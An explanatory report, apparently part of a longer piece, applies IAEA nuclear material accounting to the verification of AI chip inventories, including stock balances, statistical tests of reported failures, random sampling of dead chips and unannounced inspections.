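Receipts and witnesses can establish what happened to one dead chip, but a large site may report thousands a year. An operator that wants to divert working chips can report them as dead, and those reports will look like all the others. A verifier without the staff to follow up every report can check whether the total is suspiciously high, but it works much better to pick some of the reported chips at random and ask where they are.

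### The stock balance

Before trying either test, the verifier should check that the site's records match its chip count. The number of chips at the start of any period, plus arrivals and minus documented departures, should equal the number present at the end. For example, a site that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 5,100 and documents 5,000 departures should end it with 100,100. If the verifier finds only 100,060, the site needs to explain the missing 40.

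The word "documented" is the weak point, because if the operator's own statement counts as a document, the operator can record the 40 chips as failed and scrapped. Recorded departures then rise to 5,040 and the balance closes exactly, even if all 40 chips are running in another building.

### How nuclear inspectors use the same balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, calls the gap "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation:

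*MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE*

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. In the example above, MUF was 40 before the operator added its false entries and zero afterwards.

The form of the material determines how worrying a gap is. Accounts at plants that process powders and liquids never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. At a plutonium reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation). At most reactors, the material stays in identifiable items such as fuel assemblies, so MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other value. Chips are also identifiable items, so measurement error can't explain a missing chip.

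An operator therefore has to falsify the records to hide a missing chip. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for inventory changes, such as discards and losses, that let a diverter set material unaccounted for (MUF) to any value if nobody verifies them. A false failure report can hide a missing chip in the same way.

Other nuclear bookkeeping entries have rough counterparts too, though the matches in the right-hand column are only illustrative.

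| IAEA entry | What it covers | Nearest event for a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Measured discard | Material measured, then disposed of so that it is unfit for nuclear use | Witnessed shredding |
| Retained waste | Material judged unrecoverable for now and kept in storage | A dead chip in a sealed storeroom |
| Other loss | Accidental loss or theft | A chip that a carrier loses |
| Accidental gain | Material that nobody expected | A "scrapped" chip found in a cupboard |
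| Nuclear loss | Material that reactions or decay turn into other elements | None |

Retained waste leaves the inventory but stays under safeguards, and it seems sensible to treat stored dead chips the same way. The last row shows a disadvantage for chip verifiers. A nuclear inspector can calculate how much plutonium-241 should have decayed in a year, but a chip verifier has no comparable way to predict how many accelerators should have failed.

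The IAEA also matches each shipment to a receipt at the other end and sends states the results twice a year. A regulator could do the same for chips returned to vendors, where an operator may remove a chip from its records days before the vendor adds it to its own.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips are easy to count, but a chip's label can be moved to another object. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, describes an alleged scheme that used this method. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants allegedly sent huge numbers of them on to China. To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, they allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas. According to the indictment,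 surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the dummies before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

One of the three defendants, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

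If the inspectors had only compared serial numbers with a list, they would have found nothing missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests checking serial numbers first and then having a powered-on chip attest. Attestation would expose a dummy presented as a working server, but it doesn't help with a chip that the operator has reported dead. Nobody expects that chip to power on, so a dummy is most convincing among failed hardware.

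Repairs cause a further problem because the IAEA relies on counting items only where the items stay intact, and boards don't stay intact when a depot moves chips between them. Nuclear accountants have a similar difficulty when an operator renames or merges batches, so they ask the operator to report the decrease in the old batch and the matching increase in the new one at the same time. A depot could likewise report the scrapped board and its successor in one entry.

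A stock balance would also miss chips that were never registered, much as the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that the agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to that failure.

### Testing whether the total is too high

Suppose the books balance, and the verifier wants to know whether the number of reported failures is believable. The site has 100,000 chips, and the verifier expects operators to remove 5% a year. That rate is only an illustration. It is well above the 0.45% reported at one supercomputing centre and well below Titan's worst years. The test works like this:

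1. The expected number of removals is 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000.
2. If each chip fails independently of the others, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69. About two-thirds of honest years would fall within 69 of the expected number.
3. The verifier decides how often it is willing to suspect an honest site. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, it sets the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above the expected number, at about 5,113 removals.
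4. To set off that alarm in 95% of years, false reports must raise the average by another 1.645 standard deviations. That makes 2 × 1.645 × 69, or about 227 extra removals.

Shavit does not define the "large number" of losses, but on these assumptions it would be 5,113. The IAEA generally prefers a false-alarm rate of around 1%, to limit the false leads its staff must pursue. At that rate, the smallest number of extra removals the test can catch with 95% probability rises from 227 to about 274.

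Catching 227 false reports at a site with 100,000 chips would be impressive, but it requires the verifier to know the removal rate exactly. If the estimate of 5% is uncertain by one percentage point (one standard deviation), the expected number of removals is uncertain by 1,000. The two sources of uncertainty combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

*√(69² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,002*

There must now be about 3,300 extra removals (2 × 1.645 × 1,002) for the test to catch them with 95% probability. An operator could falsely report 1,000 working chips as dead and probably go undetected. An uncertainty of 1,000 chips is 1% of the stock, the same proportion the IAEA expects at a plutonium reprocessing plant. So a verifier who relies on totals loses most of the advantage of being able to count individual chips.

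One percentage point is, if anything, generous to the verifier. The 0.45% figure comes from a fleet of 1,056 GPUs, or about five replacements a year, and chance alone could easily change a single year's count by two in either direction. Titan's replacement rate changed by far more than one percentage point within a few years.

Waiting for more data helps only if the estimated failure rate is accurate. Suppose an operator adds 100 false reports every year. If the rate is known exactly, the test has a 42% chance of raising an alarm in any one year and about a 95% chance when applied to the five-year total. But if the estimate is wrong, it is probably wrong in the same direction every year, so the error in the expected number of failures grows as fast as the number of false reports. The IAEA similarly notes that repeating a measurement does not reduce an instrument's systematic error.

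### How bad batches break the test

The standard deviation of 69 also assumes that chips fail independently, which is often false. If an operator always pulls whole servers of eight chips, the standard deviation is √8 times larger, about 195, and the test needs about 640 extra removals instead of 227.

A manufacturing defect can skew the test far more. Suppose 10,000 of the site's chips come from a bad batch and fail at 25% a year instead of 5%. The site will report 2,000 more removals than expected, a difference of 29 standard deviations. Under the test, this would count as overwhelming evidence of fraud, even though the operator had only bought faulty hardware.

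The verifier can reduce this problem by testing similar chips together. Nuclear inspectors divide material into "strata" of items with similar properties, and a chip verifier could group chips by model, production batch and age. It could then check whether the same batch is failing at other sites. A defect that only one operator reports is suspicious, although a hotter building could also explain it.

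A real defect also makes false removals very hard to detect. If the verifier expects a bad batch to cause about 2,000 extra removals, give or take several hundred, it could not detect 227 false ones among them.

### Asking for particular chips

Suppose the site reports exactly 5,000 removals, the number the verifier expected, but only 4,773 of the chips failed and the operator diverted the other 227. The verifier would have no reason to suspect the diversion from the total alone.

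The verifier can instead draw device identity keys at random from the list of 5,000 and ask the operator to account for each one. The operator must show the dead board or name the vendor, new owner or witness that signed for it, and the verifier then contacts that party. The verifier doesn't need to sample chips still in service this way, because they answer attestation requests.

Each draw has a 227 in 5,000 chance, or 4.54%, of picking a diverted chip. The probability that *n* draws all miss is about

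*(1 − 0.0454)ⁿ*

This falls below 5% at *n* = 65, so a random sample of 65 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that the operator can't produce.

The IAEA uses a similar formula to decide how many items to check. If *N* is the number of items, *D* the number of false ones and *β* the acceptable chance of missing them all, the sample size is

*n = N(1 − β^(1/D))*

With *N* = 5,000, *D* = 227 and *β* = 0.05, the formula gives 66. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula approximates the exact probability of selecting at least one defective item. The exact calculation gives 65, only one fewer.

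The table compares the two approaches. The sample sizes assume a list of 5,000 reported failures, while the tests of the total assume that the false reports come on top of 5,000 real ones. Even with no false reports, a test of the total would raise an alarm 5% of the time.

| False reports | Sample needed for a 95% chance of picking one | Chance that the total raises an alarm, rate known exactly | Same chance, rate uncertain by one percentage point |
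|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 65 | 95% | 8% |
| 100 | 147 | 42% | 6% |
| 50 | 290 | 18% | 6% |
| 16 | 853 | 8% | 5% |

Sampling works better than judging the total because the verifier doesn't need to know how many chips should have failed. It only has to find out where each sampled chip is. If a bad batch adds 2,000 genuine failures, the list gets longer and the verifier needs a somewhat larger sample, but it can still trace any honestly reported chip.

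Small diversions still take a lot of work to find. The last row uses the 16-H100 limit from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To be 95% sure of catching a diversion that small, inspectors would have to trace about a sixth of all reported failures. The random audits proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* are probably enough for a rule concerned with hundreds or thousands of chips. Under the draft treaty, accounting for every dead chip would be simpler.

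### When a sampled chip can't be found

The figure of 65 also assumes that inspectors recognise every false report they pick. If the operator has prepared dummy boards that fool them half the time, 65 draws have a 78% chance of exposing a false report, and the verifier needs 131 draws for a 95% chance.

Honest operators sometimes lose paperwork too. If it is missing for 1% of truly dead chips, a sample of 65 has a 48% chance of including at least one such chip, so a regulator that fined every operator with a gap would punish about half of the honest ones. A better response is to take a larger second sample, as nuclear inspectors do when a first sample turns up defects. In a follow-up sample of 500, an honest operator would have about five gaps, while an operator with 227 false reports would have about 23 from the false reports alone.

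Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken AI chips at a reduced price, to certify their destruction and make sure that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility. These purchases would also help check reported failures. If an operator reported 5,000 failures but sold the government only 4,700 boards, 300 would be left to account for. The price would have to be low enough that operators didn't start breaking old chips to sell them.

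### What unannounced timing adds

A random sample is much less useful if the operator learns in advance which chips were selected. On average, a sample of 65 includes about three of the 227 diverted chips, so an operator who gets the serial numbers a week ahead has to fake only about three boards. If inspectors draw the sample after they arrive, the operator has to keep 227 convincing fakes ready at all times.

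This works only if the operator commits to its list of failures before the draw. At some nuclear fuel plants, the operator regularly submits its operating data in "mailbox declarations", and inspectors then arrive at random times on short notice to compare the plant with the declarations. The log hashes that a chip operator sends to the verifier at each attestation round could serve the same purpose.

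An operator with several sites might also show the same dead boards at each one, changing the labels in between. The IAEA calls the nuclear version of this trick "borrowing" and counters it by inspecting related facilities at the same time. For chips, inspectors could also put a mark on each board they examine that is harder to remove than a sticker.

No-notice inspections are intrusive, and even nuclear inspectors use them sparingly. The IAEA's standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections of facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for other facilities. It also lets the agency carry out a portion of routine inspections without notice.

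Inspectors may not need to visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes random return requests, which might give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a selected chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The proposal is mainly about working chips and includes loan chips to limit disruption. Dead chips would be easier to send because nobody is using them. The staff who receive them would need training to spot replicas and transferred serial numbers, and owners may be able to prepare a few fakes in two days. A chip already at a vendor's depot would need to be checked there.

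### Failure rates as trade secrets

Operators may object that their failure rates are trade secrets. Competitors could learn from a published rate, and suppliers could use it to judge how badly a company needs spare parts. These risks are a good reason not to publish each operator's totals, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an inspector bound to confidentiality.

The IAEA has handled similar objections in nuclear safeguards. A state can ask it to draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive process step, and inspectors then concentrate on what crosses the boundary. A chip operator could ask for the same treatment for its repair workshop. The verifier would record the keys of the chips that entered and left, without learning what was wrong with them or how technicians fixed them.

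Sampling can also limit what an outside auditor learns. Instead of asking for the list of failures, the auditor could draw about 1,310 keys from the site's full register of 100,000. Roughly 1,245 of those chips would answer a challenge, leaving about 65 to trace by hand. If 227 chips had been diverted, the chance of catching at least one would still be about 95%, and the auditor would learn the failure rate only to within about 0.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). Sampling wouldn't hide anything from a regulator that already receives every attestation, because it can count the chips that don't attest.

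Operators could share more in aggregate. A trusted body might publish removal rates by model, age and quarter, pooled across at least five or so companies, because with only two, each could subtract its own figures to find the other's. The vendor already sees many warranty returns and could compile much of this data, but it would have a reason to play down a defect, so an independent statistician seems preferable.

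Pooled rates would improve the test of totals, but not enough to match sampling. If they cut the uncertainty about a site's rate from one percentage point to half a point, the smallest number of extra removals that the test catches with 95% probability would fall from about 3,300 to about 1,660. That is still seven times the smallest number that a sample of 65 can catch. Pooled rates would be more useful for deciding which sites to check more closely. A site that removes chips at twice the normal rate for their model and age could get a larger sample and more frequent visits while its operator tries to show that the hardware is at fault.
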